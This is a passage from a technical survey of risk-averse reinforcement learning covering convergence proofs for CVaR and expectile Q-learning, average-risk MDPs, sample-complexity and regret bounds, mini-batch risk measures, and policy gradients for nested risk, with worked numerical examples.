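*Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (Jiang and Powell, 2015) avoids the circularity by working with a finite horizon. Its algorithm stores a separate $q_t$ and $Q_t$ for every time $t$. In each round it moves forward through the horizon and updates one state-action pair per time step, using one sample for the threshold and another for the value. After every update it projects both numbers onto fixed intervals to keep them bounded.

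The proof starts at the last decision and works backwards. There is no future value to estimate at that decision, so the threshold converges as in an ordinary static problem, and then $Q$ converges too. At the step before, the target contains an error from the next step's $Q$, but that error is already converging to zero. The proof requires neither a discount factor nor different speeds for the threshold and $Q$ updates.

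Jiang and Powell show that $Q_t$ converges to the optimal $Q_t^*$ with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The step sizes satisfy the two standard conditions.
- Every pair has at least some fixed positive probability of being chosen at each step, whatever has happened before.
- The projection intervals contain the correct values.
- Costs have a bounded second moment, and the cost from each pair onwards has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

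Their theorem covers any monotone, translation equivariant and positively homogeneous risk measure that is the expectation of a sufficiently smooth function of the cost and finitely many of its quantiles. The measure need not be convex, so the theorem covers nested value-at-risk as well as nested CVaR.

Jiang and Powell also prove that, with step sizes proportional to $1/n$, the mean squared error after $n$ rounds is of order $1/n$, so the typical error falls like $1/\sqrt n$. This result requires the future cost to have a density that stays above some positive number throughout the threshold's projection interval, which they acknowledge is hard to check in practice.

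The continuity assumption fails in finite MDPs with deterministic costs, because the future cost then takes only finitely many values and its distribution has jumps. The assumption can hold if, for example, each step's cost includes a random part that has a density and is independent of the next state, as in shortest-path problems with random travel times.

For CVaR, the assumption seems to be needed more for the proof than for the algorithm. In the machine example, the distribution has two jumps and the threshold still settles at 9. A tie doesn't change the average target either. At $\alpha=0.1$, every threshold between 9 and 17.1 is in balance, so $q$ may keep moving within that range, but the average target is always $q+10\cdot0.1\,(17.1-q)=17.1$. A tie is a problem for nested value-at-risk, where the threshold itself is the value. Jiang and Powell write that small extensions of the algorithm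 can handle the general case.

A long enough finite horizon approximates the discounted problem. If every cost lies between 0 and 10 and $\gamma=0.9$, ignoring all costs after the first 88 steps changes the nested risk by less than 0.01. However, this approach needs a separate table of values and thresholds for each of the 88 steps.

A more practical problem is noise at extreme risk levels. At $\alpha=0.01$, only about one sample in a hundred exceeds the threshold, and the update multiplies its excess by 100. Jiang and Powell find that the estimates are then volatile and converge poorly. For simulators whose sampling distribution the user can choose, they propose importance sampling, which draws costly events more often and reweights the samples to correct for this. Their algorithm learns which events to draw more often while it learns the values, and they demonstrate it on an energy storage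 bidding problem.

### Two speeds for the discounted problem

With an infinite horizon there is no last step from which to start the induction. Luo and Delage instead let the threshold learn faster than the value. Their result is about evaluating a fixed policy, so the target uses the policy's average over next actions instead of the minimum:

$$X=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q(s',a').$$

The policy's own randomness is thus outside the risk measure. Both step sizes must satisfy the standard conditions, and in addition

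$$\frac{\eta_t(s,a)}{\zeta_t(s,a)}\to0.$$

For example, $\zeta=n^{-0.6}$ and $\eta=n^{-1}$ at the $n$-th visit satisfy all three requirements.

As the ratio of the step sizes falls, $Q$ changes so little while the threshold adjusts that the threshold behaves as if $Q$ were constant. It therefore converges to the value-at-risk of the current target. From the point of view of $Q$, the threshold is always up to date, and $q+\frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}[(X-q)_+]$ is exactly the CVaR of the target. In the limit of small steps, $Q$ then follows the differential equation

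$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=\mathcal T^\pi Q-Q,$$

where $\mathcal T^\pi$ is the risk-averse Bellman operator for Q-functions. Since $\mathcal T^\pi$ is a contraction, the solution converges to its fixed point $Q^\pi$ from any start.

This gives convergence to $Q^\pi$ with probability 1 in a finite MDP whose costs are bounded and have bounded densities, which again excludes jumps in the cost distribution. The sequences $q_t$ and $Q_t$ must also stay bounded, an assumption that the theorem for the expectile does not need.

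The update does not automatically keep the estimates bounded. If the threshold is at 0 and $\alpha=0.2$, the update multiplies the whole target by 5, so the next state's value enters with a factor of $5\cdot0.9=4.5$. Estimates may grow quickly until the threshold catches up. Projection, which Jiang and Powell use, can keep them bounded because the correct values lie between the lowest and highest costs, each divided by $1-\gamma$. But the proposition is about the rule without projection.

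Luo and Delage prove the corresponding result for expectiles with the one-sample rule, again for a fixed policy. The theorem of Shen and colleagues already covers the optimal values for the expectile. The proof for discounted CVaR seems likely to extend to a minimum over next actions, because the only properties of $\mathcal T^\pi$ it uses are continuity and contraction, which the optimality operator also has, but Luo and Delage do not state that version. They combine the value updates with gradual policy changes, but their propositions do not cover values learned while the policy is changing.

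In their two small test problems, a maze and a walk along a cliff, the combined algorithm for CVaR learned to take the safer path. The threshold's learning rate was always ten times the value's, whereas the theory requires the ratio of the value's rate to the threshold's to tend to zero. They also report that an algorithm with three learning rates, for the threshold, the value and the policy, is harder to tune than the expectile version.

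An earlier method by Coache and colleagues learns value-at-risk and CVaR together by minimising a joint loss. That loss is not convex, and its gradient with respect to the threshold contains a factor that depends on the current CVaR estimate. Luo and Delage remove such factors because they may make learning unstable. Their experiments do not show whether removing them helps, because they replaced the earlier method's value updates with their own when they tested it. Its poor results in those tests therefore have another cause.

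### An inner loop for general risk measures

The threshold is an example of a more general device. Huang and Haskell (2018), in *Stochastic approximation for risk-aware Markov decision processes*, consider all risk measures of the form

$$\rho(X)=\min_{y}\max_{z}\;\mathbb{E}\big[G(X,y,z)\big],$$

where $G$ is convex in $y$ and concave in $z$. A solution $(y,z)$ is a saddle point: no change in $y$ alone lowers the expectation, and no change in $z$ alone raises it. For CVaR, $y$ is the threshold and $z$ is unnecessary. The first-order semideviation uses both variables, with

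$$G(X,y,z)=X+\kappa\,(X-y)_++\kappa z\,(y-X),\qquad 0\le z\le1.$$

It is difficult for a one-sample rule because the mean appears inside the positive part. Here $y$ replaces the mean. A $y$ below the mean increases $(X-y)_+$, while a $y$ above it incurs a penalty through the maximisation over $z$, so the best choice is $y=\mathbb{E}[X]$. The form also covers worst-case mixtures of CVaRs at several levels.

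Their algorithm has two loops. For the current state and action, an inner loop draws $T$ next states and moves $y$ down and $z$ up along their sampled gradients, projecting each onto a bounded set. It then averages $y$ and $z$ over recent steps to get $\bar y$ and $\bar z$. The outer loop is a Q-learning update with the target $c(s,a)+\gamma\,G(V(s'),\bar y,\bar z)$, where $V(s')=\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$. If the immediate cost is random, it goes inside $G$ with the future value, so that its randomness also counts toward the risk.

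Huang and Haskell's convergence claim is too strong as stated. They claim that for any fixed $T\ge1$, $Q$ converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1, under the standard step-size conditions for the outer loop and exploration that reaches every state-action pair infinitely often. If it held, this would be the most general result available, because it covers optimal values, discounting and a large class of risk measures at once.

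For $T=1$, the algorithm as written never carries the updated $y$ and $z$ over to the next round, so they keep their initial values and $Q$ reaches the right limit only by luck. A larger fixed $T$ does not solve this, because the inner step sizes restart from the same value in every round, and the threshold keeps moving by a fixed amount even when $Q$ is already correct. For CVaR, any deviation from the best threshold can only raise the expected target, so these fluctuations make the learned risk too high. In the machine example, the best threshold for the next state's value is 10, and the expected target increases on both sides of it.

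The proof has a gap because it relies on a lemma that bounds the error in $(y,z)$ by a multiple of the error in $Q$. The lemma implies that the threshold is exact whenever $Q$ is exact, which is false because another random sample can move the threshold even when $Q$ is exact. If the inner step sizes also shrank from round to round, the fluctuations could shrink to zero, and the method would resemble the two-speed rule.

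Huang and Haskell also give a rate. For outer step sizes $1/n^k$ with $1/2<k<1$, the number of rounds needed for an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ is of order

$$\Big(\frac{\ln(1/\delta\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}\Big)^{1/k}+\Big(\ln\frac1\epsilon\Big)^{1/(1-k)}.$$

This bound has the same form as a known one for ordinary Q-learning. When $k$ is close to 1, the first term is close to $1/\epsilon^2$, but the second has a very large exponent.

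The conditions of this theorem cannot hold for CVaR. They require $K_GK_S<1-\gamma$, where $K_G$ limits how fast the expectation of $G$ changes with $(y,z)$, and $K_S$ limits how far the saddle point moves relative to the resulting change in that expectation. If the saddle point moves by a distance $r>0$, the expectation changes by at most $K_Gr$, so $r\le K_SK_Gr$ and the product $K_GK_S$ is at least 1, which violates the requirement. For CVaR the saddle point does move, because adding a constant to all values of $Q$ adds the same constant to the threshold. Huang and Haskell's theorem therefore does not establish the formula for the rate. The formula is still a plausible guess, supported by their numerical experiments, in which convergence was nearly as fast as that of standard Q-learning.

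### Learning the long-run average risk

Some systems run indefinitely and have no natural discount factor, such as a communication network or a supply chain. The usual objective is then the average cost per step. Its risk-averse version is the nested risk of the first $T$ costs, without discounting, divided by $T$ as $T$ grows. Under suitable conditions the optimal average $g$ and a function $h$ of the state solve

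$$g+h(s)=\min_a\big\{c(s,a)+\rho_{s,a}(h)\big\}.$$

The function $h$ measures how much worse it is to start in one state than in another. The equation determines $h$ only up to a constant, because it still holds if the same number is added to $h$ in every state.

Ordinary value iteration can compute $g$, but its values grow without limit and eventually exceed what a computer can store. Wang and Delage (2025), in *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs*, use relative value iteration, which subtracts a reference value after every sweep. They prove it converges to the optimum for a general class of dynamic risk measures. Earlier versions covered only the expectation and entropic risk.

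The machine example converges in three sweeps with the good state as the reference, CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ and $h=0$ at the start. The first sweep gives 0 for the good state and 10 for the broken one. In the second, running has value 5 and maintaining has value 1, so the good state has value 1 and the broken state 10. Subtracting the reference value leaves 0 and 9. The third sweep gives the same result, so the algorithm has converged, and the amount it subtracts, 1, is the optimal average risk. Always running the machine has an average risk of 3.33, although its average expected cost is only 0.91.

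For learning without known probabilities, Wang and Delage remove the bias from the sampled risk with multilevel Monte Carlo. This technique relies on the fact that the bias shrinks as the sample grows. In the first table of this section, the average weight on a breakdown rises from 0.10 with one sample to 0.19, 0.34 and 0.43 as the sample doubles. The correct weight of 0.50 is therefore the first weight plus all later increases: $0.10+0.09+0.15+0.08+\dots$

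The algorithm estimates this infinite sum by drawing one of its terms at random. It picks a level $N=0,1,2,\dots$ with probability $p_N$, draws $2^{N+1}$ next states and computes

$$\hat\rho_{1}+\frac{1}{p_N}\Big(\hat\rho_{\text{all}}-\tfrac12\hat\rho_{\text{first half}}-\tfrac12\hat\rho_{\text{second half}}\Big),$$

where each $\hat\rho$ is the risk of the corresponding part of the sample and $\hat\rho_1$ uses a single next state. The term in parentheses is on average the increase from $2^N$ to $2^{N+1}$ samples. Dividing by $p_N$ compensates for how rarely the algorithm picks that level, so the estimate has the correct mean. The probabilities $p_N$ must fall fast enough to keep the expected number of samples finite, but not so fast that the division makes the variance infinite.

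Wang and Delage prove that Q-learning with such estimates converges to the optimal average risk under weak conditions that CVaR, utility-based shortfalls and many other popular measures satisfy. The estimator does not depend on the average-cost setting and would also remove the bias in a discounted problem. Its main limitation is that it needs many independent next states from the same state and action. A simulator can supply them, but a real machine that has just broken down cannot return to its previous state for another draw.

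For utility-based shortfalls, Wang and Delage also propose a rule that uses one observed transition at a time and can learn from data generated by another policy. It converged in their experiments, but they leave open whether it converges in general. The proof for the discounted case does not apply directly, because the factor $1-\ell\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ equals 1 when $\gamma=1$, so it no longer gives a contraction.

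## How much data is enough for a near-optimal policy?

With a simulator that can start from any state, the number of samples needed for nested CVaR grows polynomially with the planning horizon, and at least in proportion to $1/\alpha$ as the risk level $\alpha$ falls. Without such a simulator, the number can grow exponentially with the horizon, because states that the learner almost never visits may determine the risk.

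Someone who has 10,000 observed transitions and must choose a policy needs a bound on the error at that sample size. Theorems about convergence with probability 1 do not provide one, because they concern only the limit. They would still hold for a version of Q-learning that discarded its first billion observations.

### Sample complexity

In the simplest setting, the learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns an independently sampled next state for any chosen state and action. A policy is $\epsilon$-optimal if its risk exceeds the optimal risk by at most $\epsilon$ from every starting state. The sample complexity is the number of simulator calls an algorithm needs to find such a policy with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the transition probabilities are. Analysing one algorithm gives an upper bound, while a lower bound means that any algorithm making fewer calls fails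 on some MDP.

Costs in this section lie between 0 and 1 per step, so no discounted value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon. All the bounds omit constant factors and logarithms, including the dependence on $\delta$, so they show how the data requirement scales but not how many samples a particular application needs. They cover algorithms that estimate a model or explore systematically, and do not apply to the Q-learning rules of the previous section.

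With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the upper and lower bounds for the expected cost agree at

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}.$$

### Nested CVaR with a simulator

Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, analyse the most direct method. It calls the simulator equally often for each state and action, takes the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and runs risk-averse value iteration on this estimated model. They prove the following bounds on the total number of calls:

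$$\text{necessary: }\frac{(1-\gamma\alpha)\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\alpha\,\epsilon^2},\qquad\text{sufficient: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\alpha^2\,\epsilon^2}.$$

If $\alpha\ge\gamma$, the requirement is the same as for the expected cost. The bounds always match in $S$, $A$ and $\epsilon$. For a fixed $\alpha$ below 1 they also match in the horizon, which enters with the fourth power instead of the third. A gap of about $1/\alpha$ remains between them, and it matters when $\alpha$ is small. For $\gamma=0.9$, the formulas give these multiples of $SA/\epsilon^2$:

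| Level $\alpha$ | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected cost) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 11,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.2 | 41,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.05 | 191,000 | 4,000,000 |

Moving $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.05 thus multiplies the number of calls required by between 191 and 4,000. With 100 states, 5 actions and $\epsilon=0.5$, the formulas give 2 million calls for the expected cost and between 382 million and 8 billion for nested CVaR, before the omitted constants and logarithms.

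A single state is enough to explain the lower bound. Suppose the system pays 1 per step in state $x$, remains there with probability $b$, and otherwise escapes to a state without costs. For $b\le\alpha$, CVaR raises the probability of remaining to $b/\alpha$, so

$$V(x)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma b/\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=0.05$ and $b=0.045$, the reweighted probability is 0.9 and the value is 5.26. Estimating $b$ as 0.046 gives 5.81. For the expected cost, the state with the same value has $b=0.9$, and an error of 0.001 changes the value by 0.025. CVaR makes the value 20 times as sensitive to small errors in $b$, which by itself would require 400 times as many samples. But a probability of 0.045 is easier to estimate than one of 0.9, since the variance of a single observation is 0.043 instead of 0.09. The overall factor is $400\cdot0.043/0.09\approx191$, as in the table.

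The example also explains the extra power of the horizon. Under the expected cost, a state can hold the system for a long time only if the probability of remaining is close to 1, and then the observations vary little. Under CVaR, the opponent can keep the system there for a long time even when the actual probability of remaining is small and its estimate is noisy.

The upper bound probably grows faster than necessary as $\alpha$ shrinks. Its proof lets the excess of the next value over the threshold $t$ vary over its whole range, then divides by $\alpha$. But the next value exceeds the value-at-risk with probability at most $\alpha$, so the variance of the excess is at most $\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. For one CVaR estimate, this reduces the number of samples needed from order $1/\alpha^2$ to order $1/\alpha$. A proof for the whole problem would also have to control how the errors combine over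 many steps.

### When only the worst outcome counts

Both bounds go to infinity as $\alpha$ approaches 0, but the problem can be easy when $\alpha$ is very small. Suppose every transition that can occur has probability at least $p_{\min}$, and $\alpha\le p_{\min}$. The worst possible next state then makes up the entire worst $\alpha$-fraction of outcomes, so CVaR equals that state's value, and the learner only has to find out which next states are possible. Deng and colleagues prove that on the order of $SA/p_{\min}$ calls are necessary and sufficient, regardless of $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$.

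In the machine example, where running breaks the machine with probability 0.1, this applies to $\alpha\le0.1$. A sample of 44 simulated runs includes at least one breakdown with probability 99%. Once the sample includes a breakdown, the learner can compute the exact risk of running, even if its estimate of the breakdown probability is inaccurate.

If breakdowns happened once in a million runs, the worst case would be just as bad, but the learner would need millions of runs to discover it. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* proves that no finite number of samples is enough for the worst-case measure if transitions can be arbitrarily rare, because a transition the learner has never seen may change the value by a large amount.

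### Optimized certainty equivalents

The impossibility theorem belongs to a study of a larger family of risk measures. Stated for costs, an optimized certainty equivalent has the form

$$\rho(X)=\min_t\big\{t+\mathbb{E}[\ell(X-t)]\big\},$$

where $\ell$ is a convex, non-decreasing penalty with $\ell(0)=0$ and a slope of 1 or a kink around that slope at zero. The choice $\ell(x)=(x)_+/\alpha$ gives CVaR, and $\ell(x)=(e^{\beta x}-1)/\beta$ gives entropic risk. The measure is coherent if $\ell$ consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, in which case it is a weighted average of the expectation and a CVaR. The worst-case measure has an infinite penalty for every positive excess.

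The paper proves that a finite number of samples is enough exactly when the penalty is finite everywhere, apart from some infinite penalties that merely reproduce the expectation. With $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, its upper bound for finding a policy is

$$\frac{SA\,\ell(H)^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}.$$

For CVaR, $\ell(H)=H/\alpha$, so the bound is $SA/((1-\gamma)^6\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$. This is worse than Deng and colleagues' result by a factor of $H^2$, or 100 at $\gamma=0.9$, because properties specific to CVaR are unavailable in the general proof. The lower bounds confirm that the dependence on $SA/\epsilon^2$ is right for the whole family. For a fixed coherent risk measure in the family other than the expectation, the lower bounds grow only as $H^2$, so the correct dependence on the horizon is less clear than for CVaR.

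The paper also claims a lower bound for CVaR that grows like $1/\alpha^2$, which would mean that the pessimistic upper bound has the right dependence on $\alpha$. The proof does not support this for $\alpha<1/3$. The learner in the proof must distinguish actions whose probability of leading to a bad state is close to $(1-\alpha)/2$. At $\alpha=0.05$ this probability is 0.475, well above $\alpha$, so the bad state fills the worst 5% of outcomes whichever action the learner takes, and the actions have the same CVaR. Changing the probability to $\alpha/2$ repairs the argument but gives a bound of order $1/\alpha$, in agreement with Deng and colleagues.

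Entropic risk, which is not coherent, needs far more data over long horizons. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2025) proved that the amount of data needed grows at least like $e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}$, but its upper bound contained the square of this factor. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, October 2026) removed the square, so the exponential factors in the upper and lower bounds now match. With $\beta=1$, the factor is about 22,000 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 485 million at $\gamma=0.95$. The same change in $\gamma$ multiplies the fourth power of the horizon in the CVaR bounds by only 16. CVaR limits the weight on any outcome to $1/\alpha$, whereas the entropic measure allows larger distortions as the stakes grow.

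### Regret and rarely visited states

Many learners have no simulator that starts wherever they like. They begin each episode in the same state and see only what follows from their own actions. The usual measure of their performance is regret, the total shortfall over $K$ episodes:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{\pi_k}(s_1)-V^*(s_1)\big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$ and $s_1$ the starting state. Here $V$ is the nested risk, so regret measures how risky the policies were and not how much the learner happened to pay. If regret grows like $\sqrt K$, the average shortfall per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

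Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study nested CVaR over episodes of $H$ steps without discounting. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes and computes the CVaR values backwards from the last step. It then makes every estimate more optimistic by a margin proportional to $\frac{H}{\alpha\sqrt n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the state-action pair. An action that the learner has rarely tried therefore looks attractive until the data show otherwise. With high probability, and up to constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

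$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{w_{\min}}},\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha^{H-1}}}\Big\}\cdot\frac{HS\sqrt{KHA}}{\alpha}.$$

$w_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability with which any policy visits any state at a given step. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $H=4$, the second term in the minimum is about 89. If $w_{\min}$ is at least 0.01, the first term is at most 10 and gives the better bound.

The minimum reflects a real difficulty, because a similar factor appears in Du and colleagues' lower bound. Suppose that at each of three steps a bad transition occurs with probability 0.05, and otherwise the system is safe for the rest of the episode. After three bad transitions, the learner must choose between two actions whose risks differ by 0.1. Nested CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ raises the probability of each bad transition to 1, so the wrong choice adds 0.1 to the regret in every episode. But the learner reaches this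 choice only once in 8,000 episodes on average. If it needs 100 visits to tell the actions apart, it needs about 800,000 episodes. Under the expected cost, the same mistake adds only 0.1/8,000 per episode, so a learner could ignore it for a long time with little regret.

Deng and colleagues convert the lower bound into an episodic sample requirement of order $A/(\epsilon^2\alpha^{H-1})$ and describe their own polynomial bounds as tighter. But their bounds assume a simulator, which can start directly in the state after the three bad turns, so the factor of 8,000 disappears. The exponential lower bound still holds for a learner that has to reach that state by itself.

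At $\alpha=1$, the upper bound is a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$ larger than the best known bound for the expected cost. In the opposite limit, where only the worst path counts, Du and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected regret is bounded by a constant regardless of the number of episodes. The learner makes no further mistakes once it has seen the worst next state for each relevant action. But it can't be sure when this has happened, because an unseen state may be worse, so they leave open how to certify a good policy for this objective after finitely many episodes.

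### Mini-batch risk measures

Estimating CVaR from a few next states gives a biased result, as the previous section showed. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, revised in November 2026, avoid the bias by changing the objective. They draw a fixed number $N$ of next states, apply an ordinary coherent measure to this small sample, and define the risk as the expectation of the result:

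$$\rho^{(N)}(V)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\rho\big(V(Y^1),\dots,V(Y^N)\big)\big].$$

Here $Y^1,\dots,Y^N$ are independent next states, and $\hat\rho$ is the risk measure applied to the sample with equal weight on each draw. The expectation preserves all four coherence axioms, so $\rho^{(N)}$ is also coherent. Each batch gives an unbiased estimate of $\rho^{(N)}$ by definition, and $N$ stays fixed at a small value.

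The simplest example takes the larger of two values. Always running the machine then has a nested risk of 14.60, which is correct under the new objective but was a wrong estimate of the CVaR value in the previous section. The drawback is that the new objective is less cautious. With $N=2$ it can at most double an outcome's probability, whereas CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ can multiply it by up to 5. Like Wang and Delage's estimator, the method also needs several draws from the same state and action.

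To handle problems with too many states for a table, Ruszczyński and Zhang add a multipattern assumption. Every state-action pair has $d$ known features $\varphi_j(s,a)$, which are non-negative and sum to 1, and its risk is a mixture of $d$ unknown coherent measures:

$$\rho_{s,a}(V)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\varphi_j(s,a)\,\rho_j(V).$$

The immediate cost must also be linear in the features. The patterns $\rho_j$ may differ between time steps but not between states, so experience in one state carries over to others with similar features. The assumption holds exactly for any finite problem if each state-action pair has its own pattern, but then $d=SA$ and experience with one pair doesn't carry over to others.

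Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards through the steps and fits the Q-function by regularised least squares to the batch results of all earlier episodes. It lowers the estimated cost of actions whose features it has rarely seen, as Du and colleagues' optimism does. During the episode it draws $N$ next states at every step and continues from one of them, chosen at random. For $N\ge2$, Ruszczyński and Zhang prove that with high probability the regret is at most of order

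$$d^{3/2}\,H\,N^{H-1}\sqrt K$$

up to logarithms. For $N=1$, which is the expected cost, it is $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$.

The factor $N^{H-1}$ arises because the maximum of $N$ non-negative errors is at most their sum, so the risk of an error is at most $N$ times its expectation, and this multiplication can recur at every step. In the exact bound, the horizon factor is $1+N+\dots+N^{H-1}$, which for $N=2$ is 255 at $H=8$ and about a million at $H=20$. If a risk measure never multiplies a probability by more than $c$, then $c$ can replace $N$ in the bound. For an equal mixture of the average and the maximum of two draws, $c=1.5$, and the factor at $H=8$ falls to about 49. For a mini-batch semideviation, $c=1+\kappa$ for every batch size.

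Ruszczyński and Zhang note that exponential growth is unavoidable in general, and cite a lower bound for entropic risk. Du and colleagues' lower bound for CVaR is more relevant because CVaR, unlike entropic risk, is coherent. But their upper bound contains only the factor $\sqrt{c^{H-1}}$, where $c=1/\alpha$, so the factor $N^{H-1}$ may be larger than necessary.

### Tests of the mini-batch method

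The first test is an assignment problem with a known solution. Eight jobs with random values arrive one at a time, and the decision maker must assign each to one of the remaining workers before seeing the next. The expected reward of an assignment is the job's value times the worker's weight. When the objective is expected total reward, the optimal policy earns 2.4492 on average. After 5,000 training episodes, the algorithm with two draws per step earned 2.4486. A "lazy" version, which the regret theorem does not cover, usually reuses earlier optimal actions instead of recomputing them. It earned 2.4488 and took 835 seconds instead of 1,907.

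When rewards are deterministic, the optimal policy under the mixture of average and worse draw is the ordinary optimal policy for a more pessimistic distribution of future job values. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, the decision maker plans as if the average future job were worth 0.417 instead of 0.5. In the experiment, the lazy version lowered the standard deviation of the total reward from 0.608 to 0.585 and the mean from 2.449 to 2.432. Ruszczyński and Zhang say the effect is small because the problem leaves little room to control risk.

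The second test is a bandit problem in which the decision maker divides capital among five options with unknown returns. Over four rounds, the risk-averse policy sometimes had both a higher mean and a lower standard deviation. Ruszczyński and Zhang think this is probably because risk aversion compensates for errors in a crude linear model. Over eight rounds, the usual trade-off appeared, with risk aversion lowering the mean from 13.01 to 12.96 and the standard deviation from 2.41 to 2.34.

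These experiments support the method's practical use more than they test the regret bound. The theorem requires an exploration bonus coefficient of at least $2dH$, which is 128 for eight features and eight steps before a logarithmic factor, but the assignment experiments use 0.1. The experiments also report the mean and standard deviation of the total reward, whereas the algorithm optimises the nested mini-batch risk.

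## How is the policy gradient of a nested risk computed and estimated?

The gradient of a nested risk looks like the ordinary policy gradient with two changes. A cost measured relative to a threshold replaces the Q-function, and the expectation is taken over the reweighted transitions instead of the real ones. With a known model, we can compute this gradient exactly. Estimating it from experience is much harder, because an agent in the real system cannot make bad outcomes occur as often as they do under the reweighted transitions.

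### Differentiating a worst case

Tamar and colleagues derived the gradient formula in 2015 for action randomness inside the risk measure, so the policy's own random choices count as risk. Let the policy $\pi_\theta$ depend on adjustable parameters $\theta$, and let the cost $C(s)$ depend only on the state. The risk measure then applies to the mixture of transitions over all actions,

$$P_\theta(s'|s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a),$$

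and the value of the policy solves

$$V_\theta(s)=C(s)+\gamma\max_{\xi\in\mathcal U}\sum_{s'}P_\theta(s'|s)\,\xi(s')\,V_\theta(s').$$

A change in $\theta$ affects the right-hand side through the probabilities $P_\theta$, the values of the next states, and the worst-case weights $\xi$. The effect through the weights is the difficult one to handle, because for many risk measures they have no explicit formula.

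The Lagrangian of the maximisation problem removes this difficulty. For CVaR it is

$$L(\xi,\lambda)=\sum_{s'}P_\theta(s'|s)\,\xi(s')\,V_\theta(s')-\lambda\Big(\sum_{s'}P_\theta(s'|s)\,\xi(s')-1\Big),\qquad 0\le\xi\le\frac1\alpha.$$

The weights $\xi$ may give a total probability above 1, but $L$ includes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of excess. At the optimal $\lambda$, exceeding 1 does not increase $L$ above its value at the optimal $\xi$, and this value equals the risk. The optimal $\xi$ and $\lambda$ form a saddle point, where $\xi$ maximises $L$ and $\lambda$ minimises it.

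Other risk measures may put further constraints on the weights, each with its own multiplier. Tamar and colleagues assume that these constraints have known formulas that are smooth in the probabilities, and that some weighting satisfies all the inequalities strictly. CVaR, the semideviation and weighted averages of CVaRs at several levels all meet these assumptions.

The envelope theorem now gives the derivative. Wherever the risk is differentiable in $\theta$, its gradient equals the gradient of $L$ with $\xi$ and $\lambda$ held fixed at the saddle point. The weights do change with the policy, but they are already optimal, so a small adjustment to them has no first-order effect on the result. Only the first two effects of $\theta$ remain, and the product rule separates them:

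$$\nabla V_\theta(s)=\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a|s)\,h(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\theta(s'|s)\,\xi_s(s')\,\nabla V_\theta(s'),$$

$$h(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\xi_s(s')\,\big(V_\theta(s')-\lambda_s\big).$$

The first term is the effect of choosing actions differently in $s$ itself, and the second is the effect of choosing them differently later. If the constraints depend on the probabilities, $h$ contains their derivatives as well. (Tamar and colleagues print $\gamma V_\theta-\lambda$ where the derivation gives $\gamma(V_\theta-\lambda)$, the form that Huang and colleagues use.)

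### Unrolling the recursion

This equation has the same structure as the Bellman equation for an expected cost. The gradient takes the place of the value, $\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a|s)\,h(s,a)$ takes the place of the immediate cost, and the system follows the reweighted transitions. Inserting the equation into itself again and again gives the policy-gradient theorem:

$$\nabla V_\theta(s_0)=\mathbb E_\xi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,h(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

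The logarithm comes from the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the sum over actions into an average over actions drawn from the policy. The subscript $\xi$ means that the states follow the transitions $P_\theta(s'|s)\,\xi_s(s')$, while the action $a_t$ still comes from the unweighted policy. Drawing the action and the next state together from the reweighted distribution would select bad actions too often and count the weights twice, because $h$ already contains them.

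For CVaR, the worst-case weights are $1/\alpha$ above the value-at-risk and 0 below it. The opponent puts weight on a next state only if its value is at least the price, so the multiplier $\lambda_s$ is this same threshold, a $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the next state's value, and

$$h(s,a)=\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}\big[(V_\theta(s')-\lambda_s)_+\big].$$

An action scores badly if it often leads to next states above the threshold, or to next states far above it. Differences between next states below the threshold do not affect the score.

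The three-state example from the first section illustrates the formula. From the start, the system moves to a bad state with cost 1 or a good state with cost 0, then returns to the start. A safe action leads to the bad state with probability 0.2, and a risky action with probability 0.8. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha=0.5$ and the policy picks the risky action with probability $\theta=0.25$. The bad state then has probability 0.35, which CVaR doubles to 0.7. The values are 3.32 at the start, 2.98 in the good state and 3.98 in the bad state.

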